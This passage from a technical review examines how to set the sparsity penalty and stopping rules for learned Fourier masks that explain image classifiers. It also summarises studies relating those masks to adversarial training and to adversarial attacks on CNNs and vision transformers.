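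So for a neural network, the conditions describe a mask at which gradient descent may stop, which is not necessarily the best mask. They still provide a quick way to detect an unfinished mask, because a weight of zero with a benefit well above λ has not converged.

### Reported values of λ

Published L1 weights for Fourier masks span almost three orders of magnitude. Karantzas and colleagues chose theirs by a simple grid search. *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (Basile and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection.

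| Source | Masks | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Karantzas and colleagues | single images | 0.07 |
| Karantzas and colleagues | whole validation set | 0.2 |
| Basile and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images | 0.5 |
| Basile and colleagues | Imagenette images | 0.01 |
| Basile and colleagues | whole classes | 0.001 |

The table lists an L1 weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for Imagenette. Basile and colleagues train a separate map for each colour channel, so each mask has 3,072 entries for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for Imagenette. If the penalty is a plain sum, the penalty on a full mask is nearly the same for both datasets, at 0.5 × 3,072 = 1,536 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 1,505 for Imagenette. Basile and colleagues do not report these totals and describe the penalty only as an ℓ1 norm. That normally means a sum, but some programs divide by the number of entries. In that case, the penalties on full masks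 would be 0.5 and 0.01, a 50-fold difference.

The cost of a full mask is more informative than λ because it limits how much weight the best mask can have. The best mask cannot cost more than the empty one, so its penalty is at most the loss of the empty mask, D(0). Dividing by the cost of a full mask gives

average weight ≤ D(0) / (cost of a full mask)

If a ten-class classifier gives every class equal probability on a blank image, its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. With a full-mask penalty near 1,500, the average mask weight could then be at most 0.15%, which is a total weight of about 4.6 for CIFAR-10 and 230 for Imagenette. If the penalty is instead an average, the same formula gives limits above 100%, which don't constrain the mask. The same printed λ could therefore cause severe pruning or hardly any.

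The limit is slightly lower for the single-image masks of Karantzas and colleagues because their matching loss is 1, not 0, when the mask changes nothing. Suppose the label's probability is 0.95 on the original image and 0.2, which is chance for their five classes, on a blank one. The matching loss of the empty mask is then about 11.3, and at λ = 0.07 the total weight is at most (11.3 − 1)/0.07, or about 148. This fits their description of the masks as very sparse. However, the limit applies only to the best mask, and training can stop at a worse one.

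Kolek and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by reporting λ multiplied by the number of mask entries, which is the penalty on a full mask. They used values from 20 to 80 for wavelet masks and from 3 to 20 for pixel masks. The squared distance between two probability vectors is at most 2, so when it is used as the distortion, the best wavelet mask has an average weight of at most 10% at a value of 20 and at most 2.5% at 80.

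### Why λ does not transfer

The simplest conversion is between summed and averaged penalties. For a mask with K entries, an averaged penalty with weight λ is the same as a summed penalty with weight λ/K. A CIFAR-10 mask has 3,072 entries, so an averaged penalty with a λ of 0.5 is the same as a summed penalty with a weight of about 0.00016. Copying λ between a program that averages and one that sums therefore changes the penalty by a factor of 3,072.

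Image size is harder to correct for. The total benefit of all the frequencies on the original image depends on the pixels and their gradients, and there is no particular reason to expect it to grow with the number of coefficients. Suppose that in a larger, more detailed image the same total is spread evenly over 49 times as many waves, which is the ratio between the Imagenette and CIFAR-10 masks. Each wave then has 1/49 of the benefit, so a summed penalty needs a λ about 49 times smaller to keep the same share of waves. The λ values that Basile and colleagues use for the two datasets differ by almost exactly this factor.

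An averaged penalty makes the adjustment automatically, but it can do so even when none is needed. If a 32 × 32 image is enlarged smoothly to 224 × 224 and the classifier responds to it as before, the original waves keep their benefits and the new high-frequency entries have almost none. A summed penalty with the old λ would select the same waves. An averaged penalty would divide λ by 49 times as many entries and so select weaker waves that were previously excluded. Neither convention reliably allows the same λ to be used across image sizes, so λ needs a new search whenever the size changes.

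The penalty's effective strength also depends on the number of images. For a dataset mask, the objective of Karantzas and colleagues sums 1,934 exponentials but includes the penalty only once. Their λ of 0.2 therefore amounts to about 0.0001 per image, nearly 700 times weaker than the 0.07 they use for single images. A frequency can stay in the dataset mask if it helps every image very slightly or a few images a lot.

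The matching cost also changes the effect of λ during training, because its gradient carries the factor 2Δ · exp(Δ²), where Δ is the change in loss. With λ = 0.07, a wave must reduce the cross-entropy by 0.35 per unit of weight to be kept when Δ is 0.1, but by only 0.013 when Δ is 1. The penalty is therefore harder to overcome while the prediction is nearly intact than after the mask has damaged it. A plain cross-entropy objective applies the same threshold throughout, so a λ chosen for one objective is a poor guide to the right λ for the other.

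The very low λ that Basile and colleagues use for class-level masks probably reflects variation within a class. If each image depends on somewhat different waves, any one wave helps less on average across the class than it does on the images that depend on it. A λ tuned to single images would then remove waves that many images in the class depend on.

### Budgets, thresholds and binary masks

Since the trouble with λ is that it controls sparsity only indirectly, several methods set the size of the mask more directly.

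*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) replaces the penalty with a fixed budget. It minimises the distortion over masks whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most k. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm suits this constraint. At each step it finds the k entries with the largest benefits and moves the mask part of the way towards the on/off mask that contains only those entries. The budget is easy to interpret and does not depend on the scale of the loss. But it limits the sum of the weights, not the number of nonzero weights, so it doesn't prevent shrinkage. In the four-wave example, a budget of 1.5 gives (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0), the same mask as λ = 0.2.

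For each budget in that example, some λ gives the same mask, but this is not true in general. For the two waves that work only as a pair, a budget of 1 gives the mask (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.75. No λ selects that mask, because either the empty mask or the full one always has a lower sum of loss and penalty. A sweep over λ can therefore jump from a large mask to a much smaller one.

A threshold is a compromise between a penalty and a budget. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, explain classifiers of sound and other time series with masks on frequency bands, and they also apply the same penalty to a mask on single Fourier coefficients. For a mask with L entries the penalty is

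λ · max(‖m‖₁/L − r, 0)

This penalty is zero until the average weight exceeds the ratio r, and above r it works like an ordinary averaged L1 penalty. If λ is large enough, the average weight settles at r and raising λ further has no effect, which may be why Brüsch and colleagues could leave λ at 1 for all their datasets. In the four-wave example, r = 0.375 and λ = 1 again give the weights (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0).

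The value of r must still be chosen, but r is easier to interpret than λ. They suggest values between 0.05 and 0.15 and would ideally let an expert in the field decide. In their experiments, they ran a grid search on 100 random validation samples per data split. They kept the 10% of frequencies that the mask ranked highest, measured the probability of the true class, and used the settings with the best result, breaking ties in favour of the simplest explanation. For the frequency-band masks, this gave r = 0.10 on five of six tasks and 0.05 on the other. The test always keeps 10% of frequencies, so it unsurprisingly favours masks of about that size. Keeping 2% might well have led to a smaller r.

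Fong and Vedaldi later worked with Mandela Patrick on *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), which fixes the area of a pixel mask. Their method sorts the mask's values and penalises their squared distance from a template in which the desired share of values are 1 and the rest are 0. A mask of half-weights is still penalised even if its total is right, so the penalty pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. They then repeat the training for several areas and choose the smallest one at which the class score passes a threshold. With the area set to half and a strong penalty, the four-wave example gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and a loss of 0.06. The method does not depend on pixels, so it should also work for frequencies if each conjugate pair counts as one entry. Its main weakness is that the sorting step strengthens whichever weights are largest at the time, which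 may make an early mistake permanent.

Relaxed binary masks treat each entry as a random switch. The hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced for pruning networks, generates each switch's value by drawing a number from a smooth S-shaped distribution, stretching it slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, and clipping it back to that range. Clipping makes exact zeros and ones possible. The penalty is the expected number of nonzero switches, which varies smoothly with the trainable parameters. It counts each frequency that is present regardless of its strength, so it creates no pressure to shrink the useful ones. However, this approach makes training noisy, and λ still needs tuning.

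Gumbel top-k selection also removes λ. Kiruluta and Williams (2025), in *Reducing Deep Network Complexity via Sparse Hierarchical Fourier Interaction Networks*, use it in a new type of network, where a binary mask keeps exactly K frequencies in each patch of the input. The network adds random noise to each frequency's trainable score, divides the result by a number called the temperature, and keeps the K frequencies with the highest values. The forward pass uses the binary mask, while the backward pass uses a smooth approximation to obtain gradients. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 during the first 30% of training brings the approximation closer to a true on/off choice.

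Their results are weak evidence about explanation masks, because the rest of the network trains along with the mask and can adapt to the frequencies it receives. ImageNet accuracy was 79.8% with K = 8, 80.7% with K = 16 and 81.0% with K = 32. It is also unclear how selective these masks are. The equations define a patch of length 16 with 16 frequencies, so K = 16 would keep all of them. That setting is selective only if the patches are 16 × 16, as the paper's diagram shows, with 256 frequencies each.

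To use the same technique for explanation, one would freeze the classifier and train only the scores, one per conjugate pair. The resulting mask would keep exactly K waves at full strength, as the L0 problem requires. This would not guarantee a solution to that problem, because the gradients are approximate and the search can still end at a poor mask. Otherwise, it would be the obvious choice for the few people who know K in advance.

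### Choosing λ by a sweep

Most published frequency masks use a plain L1 penalty, and the practical way to set its weight λ is to train masks at many values and compare them.

The first step in setting λ is to decide, before looking at any masks, what counts as preserving the prediction. A reasonable rule for one image is that the label stays the same and the cross-entropy rises by no more than 0.1. Without a rule, it is tempting to choose the λ that gives the most attractive picture.

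The range of λ to try is set by D(0), the loss of the empty mask. At the top of the range, λ = D(0), and with a summed penalty the best mask has a total weight of at most 1. At the bottom, λ = D(0)/K, and the penalty on a full mask equals the loss of an empty one, so the penalty is only just strong enough to matter on that scale. For a 256 × 256 greyscale image with D(0) = 2.3, the range is about 0.000035 to 2.3, which takes 17 runs to cover if λ doubles each time. If even the smallest value breaks the rule, the sweep should continue downwards.

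Each run should start from a mask of all ones. Starting from the previous mask is faster, but a pair of waves that disappeared together may be unable to return, as in the two-wave example. Kolek and colleagues report about 45 seconds for a wavelet mask with 2,000 steps and 16 noise samples per step, so 17 such runs would take about 13 minutes for a single image. A Fourier mask with zero fill needs only one classifier evaluation per step and should be faster.

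A useful record for each λ includes the loss without the penalty, the predicted label, the total weight and the number of conjugate pairs above a small cut-off. It also includes the loss and label after the surviving weights are reset to 1, because these can change the choice of λ. In the four-wave example, the mask for λ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.11, which exceeds a limit of 0.1. The reset lowers its loss to 0.06, so two waves are enough, although the shrunken masks in the table seemed to require three.

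The mask to report is the one with the fewest frequencies that passes the rule, along with the masks from neighbouring values of λ in the sweep. The exact value of λ hardly matters if halving it adds a few frequencies to the same core, but if halving it produces a very different set, the explanation depends on the chosen value. Kolek and colleagues compared explanations by eye as λ increased and found that wavelet masks changed less than pixel masks, which makes a suitable value quicker to find.

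When masks are learned separately for many images, either λ or the limit on the loss can be the same for all of them. A common λ penalizes each unit of mask weight equally, but some predictions will be preserved much better than others. Using the same loss limit instead preserves the predictions equally well and lets λ vary from image to image. This is the better basis for comparing how many frequencies different images need, because under a common λ an image can seem simple only because its mask has lost more of the prediction. For dataset masks, the sweep fits λ to the images, so the final check of the loss needs images used neither to train the mask nor to choose λ.

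## When to stop the optimisation

A mask that starts at all ones loses frequencies as training goes on, so the stopping point affects how many the explanation contains. If training stops too soon, the mask still includes frequencies that the optimiser would have removed, and a plot of the mask doesn't show which ones the classifier needs.

The four-wave example used for λ shows how large the effect can be. The waves have importances of 2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and with λ = 0.2 the finished mask is (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0). Suppose each weight starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 per step until it reaches its final value, which is roughly how Adam behaves at a step size of 0.01.

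| Step | Mask | Waves present | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.9, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) | 4 | 0.029 |
| 50 | (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 0.065 |
| 75 | (0.9, 0.6, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0.084 |
| 100 | (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.11 |

At step 50, the second and fourth waves have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, so they appear to matter about equally, although the second matters 25 times as much. The unfinished mask also has a lower loss than the finished one. A method can therefore appear more faithful than its competitor just because its training stopped earlier.

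### How long an ignored frequency takes to disappear

If a frequency has no effect on the classifier, the only gradient on its weight comes from the penalty and equals λ. Plain gradient descent then lowers the weight by the step size times λ at each step. If both are 0.01, the weight falls by 0.0001 per step and takes 10,000 steps to go from 1 to 0.

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. For a constant gradient λ, this ratio is 1, so the weight moves by the full step size whatever λ is, and reaches zero in about 100 steps at a step size of 0.01. With plain gradient descent, halving λ doubles the time an ignored frequency takes to disappear, so a sweep over λ with a fixed number of steps leaves the masks with the smallest λ furthest from convergence.

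The same arithmetic makes published settings comparable. The last column assumes that a weight starts at 1 and that its gradient is constant and comes only from the sparsity penalty.

| Source | Optimiser and step size | Steps run | Steps to remove an ignored entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basile and colleagues | Adam, 0.01 | at least 500 | about 100 |
| Kolek and colleagues, shearlets | Adam, 0.1 | 300 | about 10 |
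| Brüsch and colleagues, 32 frequency bands | gradient descent, 1 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Brüsch and colleagues, 256 frequency bands | gradient descent, 1 | 1,000 | 256 |
| Brüsch and colleagues, single frequencies of 8,000-sample audio | gradient descent, 1 | 1,000 | 4,001 |

Most of these runs are easily long enough, except for the mask on single audio frequencies. With λ at 1 and an averaged penalty, an ignored weight falls by only about 0.25 in 1,000 steps. Yet the masks that Brüsch and colleagues trained for classifying a speaker's gender are very concentrated, with an average entropy of 1.96, the same as a mask spread evenly over seven frequencies. Something other than the sparsity penalty must explain this. It may be their smoothness penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Their formula does not divide this sum by the number of entries, so a weight higher than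 both its neighbours could fall by 2 in a single step, which is more than the mask's whole range. The weights may also have started at a low value.

Noise in the gradient also makes Adam's steps depend on λ. Kolek and colleagues average the gradient over 16 random fills at each step, so it still fluctuates, and the fluctuations enlarge Adam's denominator. If they have standard deviation σ, an ignored weight moves on average by about λ/√(λ² + σ²) times the step size. With σ = 10λ, this factor is about a tenth, so removing the weight takes about 100 steps at a step size of 0.1, or 1,000 at 0.01. A run of 300 steps at 0.1 would still be long enough, but 500 steps at 0.01 would not. Training a shared mask on small batches of images adds noise in the same way.

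Very small gradients are less of a problem. A shearlet mask for a 256 × 256 image has about 3.2 million entries, and Kolek and colleagues use a λ of 1. If the penalty were a sum, this λ would limit the best mask to a total weight of 1, so the penalty is probably an average, with a gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per entry. Adam's default settings add 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which slows updates to these entries by only 3%. Plain gradient descent at the same step size would need about 32 million steps.

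### Candidate stopping rules

Suppose a mask has 1,000 independent weights, all starting at 1, and the classifier needs 100 of them at full strength and ignores the other 900. Suppose also that λ and the step size are both 0.01.

The most common rule is to stop when the total objective (the loss plus the penalty) levels off. This works well here with Adam, because the objective falls by 0.09 per step until about step 100 and then stays flat. With plain gradient descent it falls by only 0.0009 per step, so a rule that requires an improvement of at least 0.001 ends training immediately, about 10,000 steps too soon. With random fills, a single lucky draw can give an objective so low that later steps fail to beat it. Evaluating the objective on the same set of fills at every check avoids this.

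The stopping rule must also take the penalty into account, because the loss alone rises throughout the four-wave table. A rule that waits for the loss to improve would stop as soon as its patience, the number of steps or checks allowed without improvement, ran out. Basile and colleagues describe their criterion as similar to early stopping but don't give its patience or say which quantity it monitors. If it monitors the classification loss, training may end soon after the 500-step minimum, while a rule based on the total objective could continue much longer. Their minimum is five times the number of steps an ignored weight needs under a steady gradient, so the choice of quantity may matter little for single images, but it could matter a lot for noisy class-level training.

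Measuring how much the mask changes between steps has the same weakness as a fixed tolerance on the objective. In the example, plain gradient descent never changes a weight by more than 0.0001 per step, so the mask looks stable while 900 weights are still close to 1. A schedule that shrinks the step size towards zero eventually makes any mask look stable. Averaging the change over all weights can also hide the few that are still changing. If 100 of 32,770 weights are still falling by 0.01 per step, the average change is only 0.00003.

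The number of active entries, meaning those above a small cut-off, seems closer to what the user cares about, but it is useful only after the ignored weights have had time to reach zero. With Adam, these weights all fall at the same speed, so the count stays at 1,000 for almost 100 steps and then drops to 100 nearly at once. A rule with a patience of 50 steps would stop the optimisation about halfway through that period, with all 1,000 entries still active, as if the classifier needed every frequency.

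A correct prediction is a poor stopping rule because the all-ones mask satisfies it before training begins. Another option is to continue until the label changes and return the last mask before that point, but that mask barely preserves the prediction. This rule can also stop too soon, because Adam at first lowers useful weights along with useless ones, and the label may change briefly before the loss gradient raises the useful weights again. It makes more sense to check the prediction after the mask is finished.

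The conditions for a finished mask, introduced with the L1 penalty, give a better stopping rule. If a weight is above zero but its benefit is clearly below λ, the penalty outweighs the loss and the weight should still be falling. The number of such weights is the number of frequencies the optimiser has yet to remove. In the Adam run, this count is 900 at step 50 and zero shortly after step 100. It doesn't depend on the step size, and it uses gradients that training already computes. With random fills, the benefits need to be averaged over many draws. A mask that meets the conditions may still not be the best one, as with the two waves that work only as a pair.

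### Exact zeros and cut-offs

Without clipping, Adam rarely brings a weight to exactly zero. The penalty's pull has constant strength and changes direction only at zero, so a weight of 0.004 that moves down by 0.01 overshoots to −0.006. Adam's running average of the gradients still points downwards, so the weight continues to about −0.03 before turning back. With the usual settings and no noise, it then settles into swings of about 0.003 on either side of zero.

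These swings are about 300,000 times larger than the cut-off of 10⁻⁸ that Karantzas and colleagues use for complementary masks. With an unclipped Adam mask, whether an unneeded frequency counted as kept or removed would depend on the sign of its weight at the last step. A weight of −0.002 would count as removed and a weight of 0.002 as kept, although neither has much effect on the image. This error also affects tests with the complementary mask, because a frequency with a weight of 0.002 is almost absent from the masked image and completely absent from the complementary one. If the classifier fails on the complementary image, part of the failure may come from missing frequencies that the learned mask had effectively discarded too.

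Clipping solves most of this by producing exact zeros, so any cut-off from 10⁻⁸ to 0.001 gives nearly the same count. Noise can still make a few weights nonzero, so it helps to reduce the step size before the final count.

For masks that use a sigmoid, the number of weights above a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ depends mostly on how long training ran, because the sigmoid's gradient shrinks as its output nears zero. Plain gradient descent with λ and the step size at 0.01 would need about a trillion steps to bring an ignored weight below 10⁻⁸. The cut-off should lie in a gap between the ignored weights and the weights that matter. For an unclipped mask trained using Adam with a step size of 0.01, a cut-off of 0.01 on the weight's absolute value is a sensible start. Repeating the count at 0.001 and 0.1 shows whether there is a gap.

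### Early stopping against overfitting

The term "early stopping" usually refers to a different problem, overfitting in classifiers. A classifier trained for too long starts to fit peculiarities of its training images, so practitioners monitor its loss on held-out images and keep the version with the lowest loss. Karantzas and colleagues broadly followed this approach, training their classifiers for up to 50 passes through the data and saving the weights with the lowest cross-entropy.

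A mask for a single image doesn't have to generalise to other images, so stopping its optimisation early leaves the stated problem unsolved without protecting against overfitting. Class-level and dataset masks, however, can overfit. Karantzas and colleagues fitted their dataset masks to 1,934 images, and a 256 × 256 mask has about 17 independent weights for each of those images. Such a mask can discard frequencies that don't matter for those images but do matter for others. Their masks left the networks' performance unchanged, but this was measured on the same images, so it doesn't rule out overfitting.

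The usual early-stopping rule needs to change for shared masks. Under an objective that matches the original loss, the all-ones mask has zero distortion on every image, so choosing the mask with the lowest held-out distortion returns the starting mask. The quantity to monitor is the held-out distortion plus the penalty, averaged over images as in the training objective. This sum keeps falling as long as removing frequencies is also worthwhile on new images.

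Overfitting shows up as a larger rise in loss on held-out images than on the images used to train the mask. A rise in held-out loss alone is not proof, because a sparser mask usually raises the loss on all images. If the mask raises cross-entropy by 0.05 on its training images and by 0.40 on new ones, it has overfitted. If it raises it by 0.40 on both, λ is probably too high. Basile and colleagues report test accuracy with their class-level masks but not training accuracy, so any loss of accuracy could come from overfitting or from a λ that is too high.

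### A workable protocol

The following settings are a reasonable default for a mask on one image with a fixed λ:

1. Start from all ones, use Adam with a step size of 0.01, and clip the weights to [0, 1] after every step.
2. Run at least 500 steps. At other step sizes, run at least 5 divided by the step size.
3. Every 100 steps, count the conjugate pairs with weights above 0.01, and note how many of them have a benefit below half of λ. With random fills, use the same large set of draws at every check.
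4. Stop when two checks in a row find that fewer than 1% of the active pairs have such a low benefit and that fewer than 1% have entered or left the active set since the previous check.
5. Reduce the step size to 0.001 for another 500 steps, then make the final count and check the prediction.
6. If a mask has not passed after 5,000 steps, record it as unfinished.

It is worth running a sample of images for as many steps again at the original step size. If the active set changes by more than a few per cent, the minimum number of steps is too low for the whole experiment. For shared masks, the same checks should use gradients averaged over all the training images, and the objective should also be computed on held-out images.

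A paper should state the optimiser, step size, starting values and method of keeping the weights within bounds, and whether the penalty is a sum or an average. It should also name the quantity that determines when training stops, with its tolerance, patience and minimum and maximum number of steps, and give the share of masks that reached the maximum. If it counts active frequencies, it should give the cut-off and the results at neighbouring cut-offs. For class-level and dataset masks, it should also report the loss and accuracy on training and held-out images, with and without the mask.

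## What masks on Fourier coefficients have found

Most results from trained Fourier masks come from two studies of adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Karantzas and colleagues, who introduced these masks in 2022, asked which frequencies a network uses after it has learned to resist attacks. Basile and colleagues, in a 2023 study last revised in April 2025, asked whether attacks exploit the same frequencies that the network needs to classify the clean image.

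### One mask for a whole dataset

Karantzas and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image, five times. They used greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes, with 1,934 for validation. One network had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change below a limit. The other three networks were trained on images randomly scaled to between half and one and a half times the original size, shifted by up to 40% of the width and height, or rotated by up to 180 degrees.

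For each trained network, they learned one mask over all the validation images. They then divided the frequency plane into rings to compare low and high frequencies, and into wedges to compare directions.

| Training | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Shift relative to the ordinary network's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.56% | 89.20% | – |
| Adversarial | 79.62% | 78.97% | towards low frequencies |
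| Random scales | 86.62% | 86.72% | towards low frequencies |
| Random shifts | 85.86% | 85.35% | mixed, at low and middle frequencies |
| Random rotations | 68.47% | 68.17% | towards high frequencies |

No mask changed the accuracy by more than 0.65 percentage points, or about 13 images. The shifts in the masks also depended on direction. Adversarial training, for example, moved the mask towards low frequencies more in some wedges than in others, so a plot that averages over each ring would hide part of the change.

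These differences between masks are better evidence than any single mask. All five networks received the same validation images, so the advantage that photographs give to low frequencies was the same for each, and the masks should differ mainly because the networks do. The control is imperfect because the penalty weight was 0.2 throughout while the networks' losses differed, so the same penalty may have pruned some masks more than others. The rotation result also comes from a much weaker classifier, which was wrong on almost a third of the images.

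The mixed result for shifts is interesting because Karantzas and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect low frequencies. Suppose a one-layer network trains on every shift of an image up to a distance a in either direction. Averaging over the shifts multiplies the content of the loss at frequency γ by a factor proportional to

sin(2πγa) / (2πγa)

If a is 0.4 of the image width, this factor is about 0.23 for a wave of one cycle, and its size never exceeds 0.04 for waves of ten cycles or more. The loss and the weight updates that gradient descent computes from it then have little high-frequency content. Karantzas and colleagues warned that the effect would be more intricate in a deep network, and VGG11's mask supports this, so an argument from one layer is a poor guide to the frequencies that a whole network uses.

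### Low frequencies and robustness

The low-frequency shift after adversarial training agrees with results from other methods. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) describes tests on images that combine some frequencies from a clean image with the rest from its attacked version. Most of the damage came from the attack's middle and high frequencies in ordinary networks, but from its low and middle frequencies in adversarially trained ones. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely on lower frequencies, since an attack would then have to change those frequencies to succeed.

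The pattern is more complicated for other architectures and datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) includes spectra of attacks on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. On ImageNet, attacks on the ordinary version stood out more in the middle frequencies than in the high ones. The ordinary model trained on CIFAR-10 relied more on high frequencies.

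Part of the difference may come from convolution. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, trained networks with filters of different sizes and measured how much of the energy in the learned weights and the adversarial attacks lay at high frequencies. Smaller filters gave a larger share, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. They argue that this happens because a filter confined to a few pixels must spread over a wide range of frequencies, just as a single bright pixel contains every frequency. Locally connected networks, which have equally small filters but do not reuse them across the image, behaved differently, so small filters alone are not enough to cause the bias. Vision transformers had much less of it. VGG11 uses 3 × 3 filters throughout, so its mask under ordinary training may sit at higher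 frequencies than a transformer's, which would leave more room for adversarial training to lower it.

A network's robustness may not come from a preference for low frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the link between the two in networks whose internal signals had been trained to resemble recordings of human brain activity, which makes networks harder to attack. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, they took the Fourier transform of successful attacks, assuming that an attack of limited size is concentrated at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

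Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. The correlation was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition. Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer one band or the other. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside the chosen band, so that only that band carried usable information. Networks that learned to prefer 28 to 56 cycles became less robust than the baseline, despite the high correlation. Networks that learned to prefer low frequencies were at best modestly more robust, even though their reliance shifted much further than it had with the brain recordings.

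Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Their networks learned from brain recordings, not attacked images, so the experiment does not show whether the same is true of adversarial training. But if a correlation of 0.98 can be this misleading, the mask of an adversarially trained network should be read as a description of the frequencies the network uses, not as the reason it resists attacks.

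### Masks for single images

Karantzas and colleagues also trained a separate mask for each of the roughly 1,730 validation images that the ordinary network classified correctly. They attacked the same images until the network misclassified all of them, then filtered the clean and attacked images in several ways.

| Image shown to the ordinary network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean image | 100% |
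| Clean image through its own mask | 100% |
| Clean image through the complementary mask | 54.4% |
| Attacked image | 0% |
| Attacked image through the clean image's mask | 58.83% |

The scores of 100% for unfiltered clean images and 0% for attacked ones follow from how the images were chosen. Each image's own mask preserved the prediction but left only the unrecognisable texture described earlier. The complementary masks left the pictures easy to recognise but cut the network's accuracy by about 45 percentage points.

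Karantzas and colleagues connect the texture-like pictures with earlier evidence that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks recognise textures more than shapes. The network can clearly classify images that mean nothing to a person, but sparsity alone would make most of these images hard to recognise. For a typical confident prediction, the penalty limits the best mask to a total weight of about 148. Even if all of that weight went to the lowest frequencies at full strength, the result would have no more detail than a thumbnail about 14 pixels wide. A complementary mask removes so few frequencies that the picture should stay recognisable, but their removal impairs the network's classification to a surprising degree.

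The frequencies in each mask were sufficient for every image but necessary for only a little under half of them. Without those frequencies, the network still classified 54.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among five classes. For these images, the remaining frequencies held enough evidence for the correct label. Karantzas and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the drop in accuracy that the frequencies in each mask are "not only sufficient but also necessary".

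The masks also differed by class. Karantzas and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify an image's class from its mask alone, and it correctly classified 83.87% of held-out masks. Accuracy fell to 16.42% when they shuffled the labels, so the result does not come from memorising arbitrary labels. Recognising different classes may depend on different frequencies, or the optimiser may have encoded the label in the mask's shape.

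### Undoing an attack with a clean image's mask

The last row of the table shows that filtering can reverse an attack. If X is the clean image's coefficients and D is what the attack adds, the mask m turns the attacked coefficients X + D into mX + mD. The network classifies mX correctly, so it should also classify the filtered attacked image correctly whenever the mask removes most of D.

Applying the mask corrected the network's answer for 58.83% of the attacked images. Karantzas and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the masks restored the network's original performance, but in the published article they corrected this to roughly 60% of the samples. They take the recovery as strong evidence that the attack relies mostly on frequencies outside the mask. For the other 41% of images, either enough of the attack passed through the mask to keep the answer wrong, or the filtered image was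 so close to the boundary between two classes that even a small remainder of the attack could do so.

The experiment is not a practical defence, because computing the mask requires the clean image, which could be classified directly. It also needs a comparison with other equally sparse masks, since any very sparse mask will remove most of an attack's energy. A random mask would probably also lose the correct prediction, but a mask that keeps the strongest coefficients might preserve it.

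Karantzas and colleagues also compared masks for clean images on the ordinary network with masks for attacked images on the adversarially trained network. The masks for the adversarially trained network had more energy at low frequencies. Because both the network and the images changed, this comparison cannot separate their effects. The dataset masks are better evidence for the low-frequency shift because they use the same images for both networks.

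### Whether attacks use the same frequencies

Basile and colleagues focused on how attacks relate to masks. They tested three attacks, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. The ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. For each image, they trained two masks. The clean mask keeps the few frequencies that the network needs to classify the original image correctly, and the attack mask keeps the few that still make it misclassify the attacked version.

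The simplest way to compare the two masks is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they share no frequencies. Two on/off masks with 100 frequencies each, 50 of them shared, have a similarity of 0.5. Basile and colleagues found average similarities of about 0.5 to 0.6, with a wide spread between images.

Cosine similarity only detects direct overlap. If an attack always used the frequency next to the one the classifier needed, the similarity would be zero, even though the clean mask would determine the attack mask exactly. A linear correlation could detect that shift but might miss a curved relation. For example, if t is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the linear correlation between t and t² is zero, even though t determines t².

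Basile and colleagues therefore also used a nonlinear measure based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe a set of points. The points (t, t²) lie on a curve and have dimension 1, while pairs of unrelated numbers fill an area and have dimension 2. They joined each clean mask to the attack mask for the same image and estimated the dimension of the joined set. If the clean masks and the attack masks each have dimension 10, the joined set has dimension 20 when they are unrelated and 10 when one determines the other. In this example, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a dimension of 14.

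The measured correlations were between 0.56 and 0.66. Basile and colleagues conclude that the frequencies targeted by attacks correlate strongly with the network's implicit bias, the tendencies that its architecture and training method produce without anyone specifying them.

The correlation is convincing, but its cause is less clear. A clean image and its attacked version have nearly the same coefficients, and a large coefficient produces a large gradient for its mask entry. The two masks could therefore be similar because they come from the same photograph, regardless of the network's bias. One could check this by training clean masks for the same images on a second, unrelated network. If the attack masks matched these as well as they matched the original clean masks, the shared photograph would explain most of the correlation.

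A cosine similarity of 0.5 can be reconciled with the results of Karantzas and colleagues, who inferred that attacks mostly use frequencies outside the clean mask. If half of the frequencies in an attack mask also appear in the clean mask, filtering with the clean mask removes the other half, which may be enough to restore the prediction. The attack mask also has to contain more than the attack's frequencies, since the network's wrong answer may depend on the original image content as well as the added pattern.

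### Class-level masks as a defence

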